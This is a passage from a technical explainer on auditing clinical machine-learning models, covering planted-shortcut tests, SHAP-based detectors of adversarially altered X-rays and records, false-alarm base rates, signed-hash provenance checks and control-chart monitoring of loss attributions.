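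Testing on later patients has the same limitation. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) identified leakage in a model for predicting high blood pressure that its developers had already validated on the following year's records. Billing codes are also complete in every hospital's old records. To rule out leakage, the hospital can run the model live without showing staff the results, save the inputs exactly as they were at each prediction, and compare the model's live accuracy with its accuracy on old records.

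### Planting a shortcut

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have caught an existing fault, which the hospital can test by planting one. A colleague of the auditor adds a meaningless input, such as the version of an admission form, to a copy of the training data and sets it to "B" for 90% of the patients who died and 10% of those who survived. The colleague then retrains the model and checks that switching the form version in some records changes the predictions. For images, the planted input could be a small mark in one corner.

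The colleague then gives the auditor a mixture of models, perhaps 20 with the planted shortcut and 20 in which the form version is random, without revealing which is which. The counts of planted shortcuts found and false alarms raised show how well the audit works. Even if the auditor finds all 20 shortcuts, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the exercise with weaker shortcuts, such as 70% against 30%, shows how strong a shortcut must be for the auditor to notice it reliably.

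Some planted shortcuts should be hidden in an input that clinicians expect to matter. For example, the colleague could set the temperature of many survivors to exactly 37.0. Temperature would then rank high, as it should, and the auditor would find the fault only by plotting the attributions for temperature against the recorded values and noticing a sharp dip at 37.0. Real shortcuts may spread over many correlated inputs and be harder to find than planted ones, so the detection rate for planted shortcuts probably overestimates how often the auditor would find real ones.

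A check that takes less work is to use a model whose input importances are already known. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this with an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input plus terms for selected pairs. They compared the model's own ranking of inputs with the rankings from SHAP and LIME, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of input pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in the opposite order.

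| Method, applied to the explainable boosting machine | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 |
| LIME, any number of samples | about 0.626 |

A τ of 0.870 means that KernelSHAP put about 93% of the pairs in the right order. LIME ordered about 81% correctly, and using more samples did not improve this. TreeSHAP's τ was 0.884, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues had applied it to XGBoost and compared the result with the boosting machine's importances. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from real differences between the two models.

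### Why a plausible ranking does not clear a model

Angina, the normal lactate result and the planted temperature would all look reasonable in a ranked list because their names are plausible. The fault in each case lies in when or why someone recorded the input, or in which of its values the model uses.

In the discharge study, Cho and colleagues trained models on coded data as well as the language model, and these reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. SHAP showed that they relied mainly on procedure codes and demographic data, which Cho and colleagues describe as clinically plausible. The type of spine operation should affect how long a patient stays. But if the hospital's coders entered some of the procedures after discharge, the codes could also reflect what happened later in a long stay. The SHAP ranking would look the same either way, so the question remains open until an auditor checks when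 each code was entered.

Other faults don't appear in attributions. If the recorded outcome is wrong for some patients, SHAP explains how the model predicts the wrong outcome. If data from test patients influenced training, the measured accuracy may be too high while the leading inputs stay the same. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the data before filling in missing values. An auditor can verify that order only from the code.

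An audit can support a statement such as "we tested for reliance on late diagnosis codes and found none in 2,000 patients", reported with the share of deliberately planted shortcuts that it detected. The broader claim that "the model relies only on clinically valid information" also covers faults nobody tested for, so an audit can't support it.

### Interpretable models or explanations after training

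Much of this work would be easier if people could read the model directly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that a decision serious enough to need an explanation needs a model whose explanation is exact. After they removed angina and chest CT, their explainable boosting machine had an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best of the other nine models. It was no worse than any of them within a margin of 0.005 they set in advance. It also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, took about 19 minutes. Because the boosting machine's terms are separate, the researchers could delete those for sex and measure the effect.

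The counterargument is that interpretable models don't always predict as well. The boosting machine's result comes from 37 survey answers, each of which can be plotted as a curve, but an X-ray has no comparable set of inputs. If a neural network finds tumours that a simpler model misses, using the simpler model would harm patients. Zhang and colleagues accept explanations after training if developers also test their stability, report them openly and validate the model clinically. They would still keep an interpretable model as a benchmark and seriously consider using it when it is about as accurate.

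An interpretable model can still have faults. The boosting machine lost as much accuracy as the other models when Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the leaking inputs, and it missed more women than men by as wide a margin as XGBoost did. A curve showing that angina raises the predicted chance of a past heart attack would look right to any reader. With an interpretable model, the auditor does not have to estimate the attributions, but still has to find out when each input enters the record and test the model against outcomes.

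For a new model built on patient records, it makes sense to remove the leaks first and then fit both a simple model and a complex one. Otherwise, comparing them mostly measures how well each uses the leaked information. With angina and chest CT included, all ten models in the heart attack study scored within 0.003 of one another. If the complex model's remaining advantage is too small to change any patient's care, the hospital has little reason to accept explanations that are only estimates.

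## Detecting altered patient data from its attributions

Auditors checking what a model relies on normally assume that the patient data is genuine. But someone could alter an X-ray or a laboratory result before it reaches the model, and even a sound model would then give a wrong prediction. Several research groups have built detectors that use SHAP attributions to flag inputs that look altered. In tests, these detectors have worked well on images but much less well on patient records. In routine use, most of their alarms would probably be false.

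### Why an altered input might leave a trace

Suppose an attacker alters a chest X-ray so that the predicted probability of an enlarged heart rises from 0.08 to 0.92. By local accuracy, the attributions must add up to 0.84 more than before. That increase alone doesn't reveal the attack, because a patient whose heart really is enlarged could have the same prediction and the same total. A detector can work only if the alteration distributes that total across the image in a way that is unusual among genuine patients with that prediction.

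A simple model shows how this could happen. It multiplies each pixel of a 224 by 224 X-ray by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks, shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the output. Because the model is linear, the attack changes the interventional attribution of a pixel with weight $w_i$ by

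$$\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)=w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)=\varepsilon\,|w_i|$$

If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the brightness range, each attribution rises by only 0.0001 on average. But there are 50,176 pixels, so the log-odds rise by 5.0, which is enough to take them from −2.5 to 2.5 and the probability from 8% to 92%. A heart that really is enlarged might add the same 5.0 through 5,000 pixels along its edge, at 0.001 each, but then the attributions would be concentrated around the heart instead of spread over the whole image.

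Watson and Al Moubayed saw a similar pattern in a real network. The important pixels formed clusters in the chest on genuine X-rays but were scattered on altered ones.

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) give another reason to expect altered data to leave a trace in its attributions. They cite earlier work that distinguishes robust features, such as a car's wheels, from fragile patterns that people can't see but that help a network classify. A small alteration can change the fragile patterns but leaves most of the robust features in place, so the attributions should show a mixture of two classes. When an attack made a network classify a car as a cat, the attributions kept two of five bands typical of cars and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. They call this interpretation speculative.

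Studies of computer network traffic also give some support. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, ranked 39 traffic features by their SHAP values. Under one attack, a timing feature rose from 33rd place to 4th. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* describes a similar shift under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Descriptions of connection states and addresses replaced leading features such as the data rate and the number of inbound connections. Both results are rankings over many records, so they don't show that any single altered record would stand out.

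*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for models that take a majority vote among many predictions, each made from only some of the inputs. An attacker who alters a few inputs can change only the votes that used at least one of them. Enough of those votes must switch to change the majority, so the altered inputs receive credit for the new label. The paper uses this argument to guarantee that at least a certain number of the altered inputs will appear among the most important ones. An investigator can use the guarantee to decide where to look, but not to establish that anyone altered the record, because a genuine record also has a list of most important inputs.

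The hypothesis that altered data produces unusual attributions is weaker for patient records. An attacker can change a single diagnosis code instead of making small changes to thousands of inputs, and a believable false value can produce believable attributions.

### Building a detector

The auditor fixes the model file, background sample and SHAP settings, as in any other audit, and first computes attributions for genuine inputs. The inputs should come from a period for which staff have checked the data against the original scanner and laboratory systems, and should cover every scanner, ward and age group on which the model will run. All images from one patient, including any altered copies, should be in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise the detector may score well only because its training data included a nearly identical image.

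The attributions can be computed for the pixels or for a later layer of the network. Watson and Al Moubayed used the pixels. Fidel and colleagues used the layer just before the output, whose neurons combine pixels into more general features. A network with 64 neurons in that layer and ten possible classes gave 640 attributions per image. Using this smaller set makes the detector easier to train, but the auditor can no longer see directly which part of the image caused an alarm.

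A supervised detector learns from both genuine and altered inputs, so the auditor has to attack the model to produce the altered ones. Fidel and colleagues repeatedly chose an image, attack method, settings and false target class at random, and kept the altered image only if the attacked model assigned it to that class. They then trained a small neural network to tell genuine images from altered ones by their attributions.

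An autoencoder can learn from genuine inputs alone. It is a neural network that compresses a patient's attributions into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals from them. If $A$ is the autoencoder and $\phi(x)$ is the patient's list of attributions, the reconstruction error is

$$s(x)=\|\phi(x)-A(\phi(x))\|_2^2$$

Suppose that for genuine patient data, the attribution for heart rate is always half the attribution for lactate. An autoencoder that compresses the two attributions into one number can learn this rule.

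| Record | Lactate | Heart rate | Rebuilt as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0 |
| Altered, breaks the rule | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.12 and 0.06 | 0.032 |
| Altered, follows the rule | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 and 0.15 | 0 |

The autoencoder would miss the third record however large the alteration, because the record's attributions look like those of a genuine patient who is more seriously ill. Watson and Al Moubayed also tried a variational autoencoder, which compresses each patient into a range of possible values and keeps those ranges close to a standard distribution.

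The auditor then chooses the error threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Sharma and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the errors on genuine validation data, which should flag about 1% of similar genuine inputs. A stricter threshold needs far more data. With 1,000 validation images, only one has an error above the 99.9th percentile, so a single odd X-ray could determine the threshold.

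The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens after an alarm. For an X-ray, the procedure could be:

1. The software marks the prediction as unverified, and a radiologist reads the image without it. The patient's treatment continues.
2. Staff fetch the original from the scanner's own storage and compare it with the copy that the model received.
3. If the two differ, the security team looks for the cause in the processing and access logs. Compression or cropping could explain the difference.
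4. If they match, either the alarm is false or someone altered the image before the scanner stored it. Staff check that the image belongs to this patient.
5. Staff record the outcome, so that the hospital can count how many alarms were true.

### The first clinical study

Watson and Al Moubayed describe their work as the first to effectively detect attacks that alter data in electronic health records. They trained three models on two sets of records and one set of X-rays, then altered the inputs.

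| Data | Size | Model and task | Accuracy on genuine data | Accuracy on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, from an American hospital | 53,423 adult intensive care admissions and 7,870 newborns | RETAIN, death | 81% | 43% |
| Henan-Renmin | 110,300 patients with 62 features each | RETAIN, high blood pressure | 73% | 44% |
| MIMIC-CXR, from the same American hospital | 377,110 chest X-rays | DenseNet-121, enlarged heart | 82% | 0% |

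RETAIN is a neural network that processes medical histories and gives recent visits more influence, and DenseNet-121 is a neural network for images. The X-ray labels came from software that extracted them from the radiologists' reports. Watson and Al Moubayed counted uncertain mentions of an enlarged heart as positive and left out X-rays whose reports didn't mention the condition.

The records were altered with the Longitudinal AdVersarial Attack (LAVA), which makes few changes and avoids those an expert would easily notice. The X-rays were altered with two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps and limits how much any single pixel can change. It ran until the network gave the wrong answer, so the network's accuracy under PGD was necessarily 0%. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) instead keeps the overall squared change small.

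They computed attributions with GradientSHAP and tested four detectors. Two were supervised: a simple neural network and a convolutional one, which suits images. The other two were a standard autoencoder and a variational one. They compared the four detectors with two existing methods. Kernel density flags inputs that produce unusual activity in the model's last hidden layer, and ML-LOO uses leave-one-out attributions instead of SHAP values.

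The table gives the accuracy of each detector. In the last two columns, each detector was tested on an attack that was not in its training data.

| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin | X-rays, C&W | X-rays, PGD | Trained on PGD, tested on C&W | Trained on C&W, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, simple network | 77% | 81% | 100% | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP, convolutional network | – | – | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
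| SHAP, autoencoder | 65% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| SHAP, variational autoencoder | 66% | 53% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 66% |
| ML-LOO | – | – | 71% | 78% | 71% | 71% |

The X-ray tests used equal numbers of genuine and altered images, so guessing would score 50%. The supervised detectors were almost perfect on the attack they had trained on but scored between 46% and 65% on the other, because they had learned only how the first attack changes the attributions.

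The variational autoencoder was less accurate on familiar attacks but scored between 85% and 88% whichever attack was used in training. This is the main evidence for the claim in the study's title that the method is "attack-agnostic". But the autoencoder only produced the reconstruction errors. A support vector machine then learned from labelled examples to distinguish the errors of genuine images from those of altered ones. The complete detector therefore did train on an attack, and its success shows that what it learned from PGD carried over to C&W and vice versa. A threshold set only from genuine images, like the one Sharma and colleagues used, would test the claim better.

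This detector also had only a small advantage over kernel density on familiar attacks, with 85% against 84% for C&W and 88% against 83% for PGD. Watson and Al Moubayed report an improvement of over ten percentage points in all settings. The table comes close to supporting that only with the best SHAP detector picked separately for each column, and no single detector was best for every column.

On patient records, the variational autoencoder scored 66% for MIMIC-III and 53% for Henan-Renmin, compared with 67% for kernel density on both. The supervised SHAP detector did better, at 77% and 81%, but Watson and Al Moubayed tested it only on LAVA, the attack it had trained on. Its scores may not hold for other attacks on records, given how the supervised detectors fared on unfamiliar X-ray attacks. Watson and Al Moubayed think altered records are harder to detect than altered images partly because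 LAVA changes the SHAP values less than the image attacks do.

Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Machine Learning for Robust Modelling in Healthcare* (2023), repeats the experiments in more detail but has the same results table, so it isn't independent confirmation. Independent clinical replications are hard to find, and the closest comparisons come from studies of photographs, handwritten digits and network traffic.

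### Results outside medicine

Fidel and colleagues tested their detector on two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They measured the detector's AUROC for telling altered images from genuine ones.

| Images | Genuine and altered in the test set | AUROC, familiar attacks | AUROC, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,339 and 7,995 | 0.966 | 0.965 |
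| MNIST | 9,910 and 9,679 | 0.967 | 0.973 |

This detector was supervised, yet it performed almost as well on attacks it hadn't trained on. One likely reason is the variety of its training data. Watson and Al Moubayed trained on a single attack, while Fidel and colleagues trained on many and held out one combination of attack method and distance measure at a time. When they held out one version of PGD, the detector could still learn from another. To test its detector on a new attack method, a hospital would need to hold out every version of that method together.

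Sharma and colleagues worked with traffic from 105 internet-connected devices, such as sensors and smart appliances. They trained an autoencoder on the SHAP values of unaltered malicious traffic and set its threshold using only genuine data. They compared the autoencoder with a model they describe as adversarially trained, meaning that its training data included altered examples.

| Result per 10,000 records | SHAP autoencoder | Comparison model |
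|---|---|---|
| Genuine records flagged | 45 | 265 |
| Altered records missed, FGSM | 52 | 1,023 |
| Altered records missed, PGD | 0 | 790 |
| Altered records missed, DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 |

These results are much better than those of Watson and Al Moubayed's autoencoders, but there are reasons for caution. Sharma and colleagues describe the comparison model in two incompatible ways, as trained on FGSM examples and as trained only on clean data, so it is unclear what the SHAP autoencoder outperformed. Their published SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are also identical for all 39 features, which two different attacks are unlikely to produce. This may be a copying error, since the number of missed records differs between the two attacks. The features are measurements of network connections, and the study does not show how the method would work on diagnosis codes or blood tests.

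An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to evade it. Watson and Al Moubayed left this possibility to future work, as did Fidel and colleagues.

### When altered images are rare

Half the images in Watson and Al Moubayed's X-ray tests were altered. In a hospital, the share would presumably be tiny, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 images are altered, and a detector catches 88% of altered images (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 88% of genuine ones (its specificity). It would flag 88 altered images and 11,988 genuine ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

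The detector catches 88 of the 100. It also flags 12% of the 99,900 genuine images, which is 11,988 false alarms. Only 88 of the 12,076 alarms are true, or 0.7%. In general, if a fraction $p$ of images is altered,

$$\text{share of alarms that are true}=\frac{p\times\text{sensitivity}}{p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of altered images.

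| Altered images per 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 11,988 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 880 | 11,880 | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 8,800 | 10,800 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 44,000 | 6,000 | 88% |

The figure of 100 altered records is an assumption, because nobody knows the true number for hospitals. The split between sensitivity and specificity is also an assumption, because Watson and Al Moubayed report only overall accuracy. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would also score 88% on a balanced test. It would raise 3,996 false alarms and 80 true ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be true.

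If checking an image against the original takes five minutes, 12,076 alarms take about 1,000 hours, or more than 11 hours for each altered image found. Staff who find nothing in more than 99% of their checks will probably stop looking carefully.

For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 88 false alarms among the 99,900 genuine images, which requires a specificity of about 99.91%. To be 95% confident that the specificity is that high, the auditor would need to test about 3,400 genuine images without a single false alarm. The network traffic detector, with 45 false alarms per 10,000, would raise about 450 false alarms. If it caught 99 of the 100 altered inputs, 18% of its alarms would be true.

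Counting alarms by source makes better use of a weak detector. Suppose an insurer receives 500 X-rays from a clinic, and the detector's specificity is 88%. If all the images are genuine, the insurer should expect about 60 false alarms, give or take 7 (one standard deviation). If the clinic has altered 50 of them, the insurer should expect about 98 alarms, 44 true and 54 false. It couldn't tell from the alarms alone which images were altered, but it would have good reason to ask the clinic for the originals.

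### Alarms without tampering

That calculation assumes that false alarms are equally common everywhere, which is unlikely. An autoencoder flags attributions it hasn't learned to reconstruct, and a genuine image can have unusual attributions too.

A detector may wrongly flag genuine data from patients with rare conditions. For example, a person whose heart lies on the right side of the chest may have attributions unlike those of anyone in the training data. Adding such patients to the genuine sample helps, but a hospital may have only a few patients with some of these conditions. The auditor should therefore report the false-alarm rate separately for patients with implants, unusual anatomy and other features that the genuine sample barely covers.

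A new scanner can cause many false alarms at once if its images have a different contrast, because the attributions for every patient may shift. At 300 X-rays a day, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 30% would mean 90 false alarms a day instead of 3. If the alarms all come from one machine and begin on the day it was installed, the machine is the first thing to check. Gradual changes in patients or equipment can also raise the false-alarm rate.

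Detectors also mistake the model's ordinary errors for tampering. Watson and Al Moubayed explain that their supervised detectors tended to flag genuine images that the model had misclassified as well as altered ones. The X-ray model was wrong on 18% of genuine images, so flagging all of its errors would produce 18,000 false alarms per 100,000 genuine images. These flags could still warn that a prediction may be wrong, but the hospital would need to label them that way.

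The autoencoders were meant to flag only altered images, but X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart made up 40% of the images they got wrong, compared with 29% of the data set. The error rate was therefore about 1.6 times as high for these patients as for the others. If false alarms follow the same pattern, an overall rate of 12% means about 17% for patients with an enlarged heart, who most need a prompt diagnosis, and 10% for the others.

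Updating the model can also trigger alarms, because retraining can change the attributions. To measure how much they change, Watson trained the same network with different random seeds, then trained a simple classifier to tell which version of the network a set of attributions came from. If the classifier's accuracy is $M$, the separability of the two versions is

$$S=2\,|M-0.5|$$

Separability is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is always right. A hospital could measure it after each model update. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, separability is 0.8, and a detector built for the old version may flag ordinary patients as suspicious. The auditor would then have to compute new attributions for the genuine sample and retrain the detector.

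### Checks that do not use attributions

Some simpler checks work directly on the data. A range check flags impossible values, such as a negative lactate or a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one. It can also compare a result with the patient's previous results. Range checks are easy to run and explain, but they miss false values that are clinically plausible, and they aren't designed to detect small changes spread across an image.

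A provenance check tests whether data have changed since they left their source. The scanner or laboratory system computes a short code from the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Just before the model runs, the hospital computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, so the check doesn't depend on what the alteration does to the model. It also avoids most of the base-rate problem, because an untouched file always passes. But routine compression or cropping also changes the hash, so the hospital must sign the file again after each approved step. The check also can't detect false information added before the first signature, such as a diagnosis code that a clinic made up.

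Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data to make the model harder to mislead. *BioXAI-HeartNet* describes a heart disease model trained this way on inputs altered with FGSM. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the approach takes a lot of computing and often makes the model less accurate on genuine images. It also doesn't flag altered inputs, so the hospital wouldn't learn that someone had tried to alter its data.

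Their own method detects alterations by adding random noise. An attack relies on a precise pattern of small changes, which noise can disrupt while leaving the visible anatomy largely intact. If an altered X-ray's predicted probability drops from 0.92 to 0.15 when noise is added, that is suspicious. The test runs the model on eight noisy copies, takes the median prediction, and raises an alarm if it differs from the original prediction by more than two standard deviations of the changes seen in genuine images. The test depends on how real neural networks respond to noise. In the simple weighted-sum model above, random noise would cancel out on average and leave the attack's effect in place.

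Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested this on three networks and three kinds of medical image. Each cell gives the share of altered images caught, then the share of genuine images flagged, averaged over four attacks.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
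| ViT-B16 | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

Overall, the method caught 94.8% of altered images and flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. It needs no SHAP values and no second model, so it is much simpler to run than the detectors above. But these tests excluded failed attacks and images the network had misclassified even before any attack. On all 624 test X-rays for one network, with a threshold chosen by hand, the method caught 86.1% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. Some of the attacks it missed had failed to change the diagnosis and so did less harm.

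Earlier work had also used noise this way. Fidel and colleagues cite a 2019 detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, which compared a network's raw outputs with and without noise on everyday images. It caught 99.1% of images altered by one version of PGD, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, but only 91.6% of those altered by C&W, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%.

If 100 of 100,000 images were altered, a detector that catches 94.8% of altered images and flags 3.0% of genuine ones would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and only 3% of its alarms would be correct. The hospital could instead run it only on the 12,076 images flagged by the earlier SHAP detector. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, about 83 altered and 360 genuine images would remain, so 19% of the final alarms would be correct. However, a blurred or unusual X-ray might well set off both detectors, which would leave more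 false alarms than this estimate.

Other detectors work from the image itself. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes one that summarises each image in 37 numbers and relies mainly on how finely and sharply the brightness varies. The paper uses SHAP only afterwards, to explain why the detector flagged an image.

How much each check can contribute depends on where the alteration takes place.

| Check | Tiny changes to an X-ray after it leaves the scanner | Lactate changed from 4.0 to 1.2 on its way to the model | False diagnosis code entered by a clinic |
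|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | No | Only if it conflicts with other results | Only if it conflicts with the record |
| Signed hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noise test | Often | Not tested | Not tested |
| SHAP detector | Often, for attacks like those tested | Unreliable | Unreliable |

A hospital that controls its own scanners and laboratory systems should begin with signed data and range checks. A SHAP detector is more useful to an insurer or regulator that receives images from someone else and can't verify every original. They could use it to decide which originals to request, but they would need those originals to prove that an image had been altered.

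## Finding poisoned training data, altered models and broken data feeds

A poisoned training set, a replaced model file or a broken laboratory feed can affect every patient a model assesses, while an altered X-ray affects only one. An auditor can look for these wider faults in monthly averages, which may reveal shifts too small to notice in a single record.

### Attributing the model's error

SHAP can divide a model's loss among the inputs instead of its prediction. The loss measures how far the prediction was from what happened. One common choice is the squared error, $(y-f(x))^2$, where the outcome $y$ is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 otherwise. Each entry in the table of predictions becomes an average loss:

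$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y-f(x_S,Z_{\bar S})\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

SHAP keeps the patient's outcome fixed and replaces absent inputs with values from background patients. The attributions add up to the patient's loss minus the average loss when every input is absent. A negative attribution means that knowing the input brought the prediction closer to the outcome.

Suppose a single comparison patient supplied all the absent values for the sepsis patient with a predicted risk of 0.52. The auditor can then convert each prediction in the table directly to a squared error.

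| Input | Share of the prediction | Share of the loss, sepsis | Share of the loss, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.255 | −0.363 | +0.147 |
| Age | +0.090 | −0.119 | +0.061 |
| Heart rate | +0.075 | −0.098 | +0.052 |
| Total | +0.420 | −0.580 | +0.260 |

Lactate raised the predicted risk, which reduced the loss if the patient had sepsis and increased it if not. If 52 of 100 such patients have sepsis, lactate lowers the loss by 0.118 on average. Even a useful input increases the loss for some patients, so the auditor should track its average contribution.

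*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), a journal paper on TreeSHAP, tested this on records of 147,000 hospital procedures over four years. The model used 2,185 inputs to predict how long a procedure would take. Lundberg and colleagues trained it on the first year of records and treated the next three as if the model were in use.

After two of those three years, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common software bug. The model's overall loss didn't reveal the problem, but a chart of room 6's contribution to the loss clearly showed when the swap began.

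The charts also exposed two problems that nobody had planted. The input for general anaesthesia suddenly increased the loss early in the period because a temporary configuration fault had left the field blank for some procedures. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, reduced the loss at first but gradually came to increase it. New technology and staffing had changed how long it took to treat the condition by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue. The charts can therefore find real faults, but three examples can't establish how often 2,185 charts would raise false alarms.

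### A control chart for one feature

In an invented example, an auditor calculates lactate's mean contribution to a model's squared error each month. Over two years, these monthly values have averaged −0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.003. A control chart plots each new value against limits set from this history. With limits three standard deviations either side of the average, the auditor investigates any month whose value falls outside the range −0.029 to −0.011.

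| Month | Mean contribution to loss | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| January | −0.021 | −0.3 |
| February | −0.018 | +0.7 |
| March | −0.022 | −0.7 |
| April | +0.001 | +7.0 |

April's distance is (0.001 + 0.020)/0.003 = 7 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance, and lactate now makes the predictions slightly worse. This might be hard to see in the overall loss. If that loss normally averages 0.110 with a monthly standard deviation of 0.015, an increase of 0.021 is only 1.4 standard deviations.

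Months with fewer patients also show more random variation. If the usual month has 900 patients and April had 225, the expected standard deviation would double to 0.006, and April would be 3.5 standard deviations from the mean.

Monitoring more inputs produces more false alarms. If monthly contributions are normally distributed, an unchanged input will fall more than three standard deviations from its mean in about 0.27% of months. That means about three false alarms a year for 100 inputs and about 71 a year for 2,185. Widening the limits to about 4.1 standard deviations would reduce the 71 to about one.

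Wide limits are slow to detect gradual changes. If lactate's contribution rises by 0.001 each month, it takes nine months to reach the three-standard-deviation limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the deviations from month to month instead of testing each month separately. If it leaves out the first half of a standard deviation each month and raises an alarm when the total passes five standard deviations, it would detect this rise in the seventh month. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that used CUSUM charts to track the performance of clinical models.

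### Finding the cause of an alarm

Several events could produce April's point. The laboratory may have adopted a new test, coders may have started using a broader definition of sepsis, a better treatment may have made high lactate less dangerous, or someone may have altered the data feed. Lundberg and colleagues swapped the operating room labels on purpose, but a programmer's mistake would have produced the same chart.

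*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a data shift that had a harmless cause. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used a model to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring system, which tracked the input values directly, detected a shift in the latest values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme. Clalit traced the shift to a new test kit that the laboratory had introduced after March. According to the paper, the shift could have affected the final score if it had occurred in a more important feature.

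For the invented April alarm, the auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Find when and where the shift began by recalculating the contributions for each day, ward and laboratory analyser. A sudden start on the day of a software update makes the update a likely cause, while a slow rise across all wards fits a change in patients or treatment.
2. Compare the lactate values that the model received with those in the laboratory's own system. If they differ, the fault lies between the two.
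3. Ask clinicians to reclassify a sample of April's outcomes under the old definition. If lactate's contribution returns to about −0.020, the change in coding explains the alarm.
4. Search laboratory notices, coding guidance and software release notes for an approved change.
5. If none explains the shift, look for unapproved changes in the access logs of the laboratory system, the feed and the model server.

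| Cause | Values match the laboratory's? | Outcomes use the old definition? | Approved change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test kit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New coding rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Better treatment | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Bug in a software update | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with the feed | No | Yes | Usually no |

A bug and an attack can look identical in the first two checks. An attacker might also hide the alteration in an approved update, so an approved change doesn't rule out tampering.

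Shapley values can also divide a fall in performance among possible causes. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this for models that outline structures in medical images. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.10 after a hospital changes its scanner and begins to treat older patients. If the scanner alone would lower accuracy by 0.06 and the older patients alone by 0.03, averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes could be made assigns 0.065 to the scanner and 0.035 to the patients.

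The paper estimates such combinations by reweighting the training images to resemble the new ones in one respect at a time. The analyst must first supply a causal diagram that includes every candidate cause. If the diagram omits tampering, the method will attribute the effect of tampering to the other causes.

### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

Attributing the loss requires patients' outcomes, which may arrive too late to prevent harm. Suppose a model predicts at discharge whether a patient will return within 30 days, and a data feed breaks on 1 March. The outcome for the last March patient isn't known until 30 April, so the March average can't be calculated until two months after the fault began. At 1,000 discharges a month, the model will have made about 2,000 predictions from faulty data by then. Weekly averages would reduce the wait to about five weeks, but each would cover about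 a quarter as many patients and vary about twice as much.

Plotting March early would introduce a bias, because the first outcomes to arrive would all be readmissions. A patient who returns on day 3 has a known outcome that day, but a patient who stays well has none until day 30. *DEPLOYR* describes a system at Stanford Health Care that avoids confusion over timing by saving the inputs and time of each prediction, then adding the outcome once it is observable.

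In the meantime, the hospital can monitor quantities that don't require outcomes. *TRIAGE* recommends tracking predicted risks, the model's confidence and the input values, and checking subgroups separately because a stable average can hide a shift in one of them. Ordinary attributions can also be calculated without outcomes. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) tested whether these attributions could reveal how an emergency department changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

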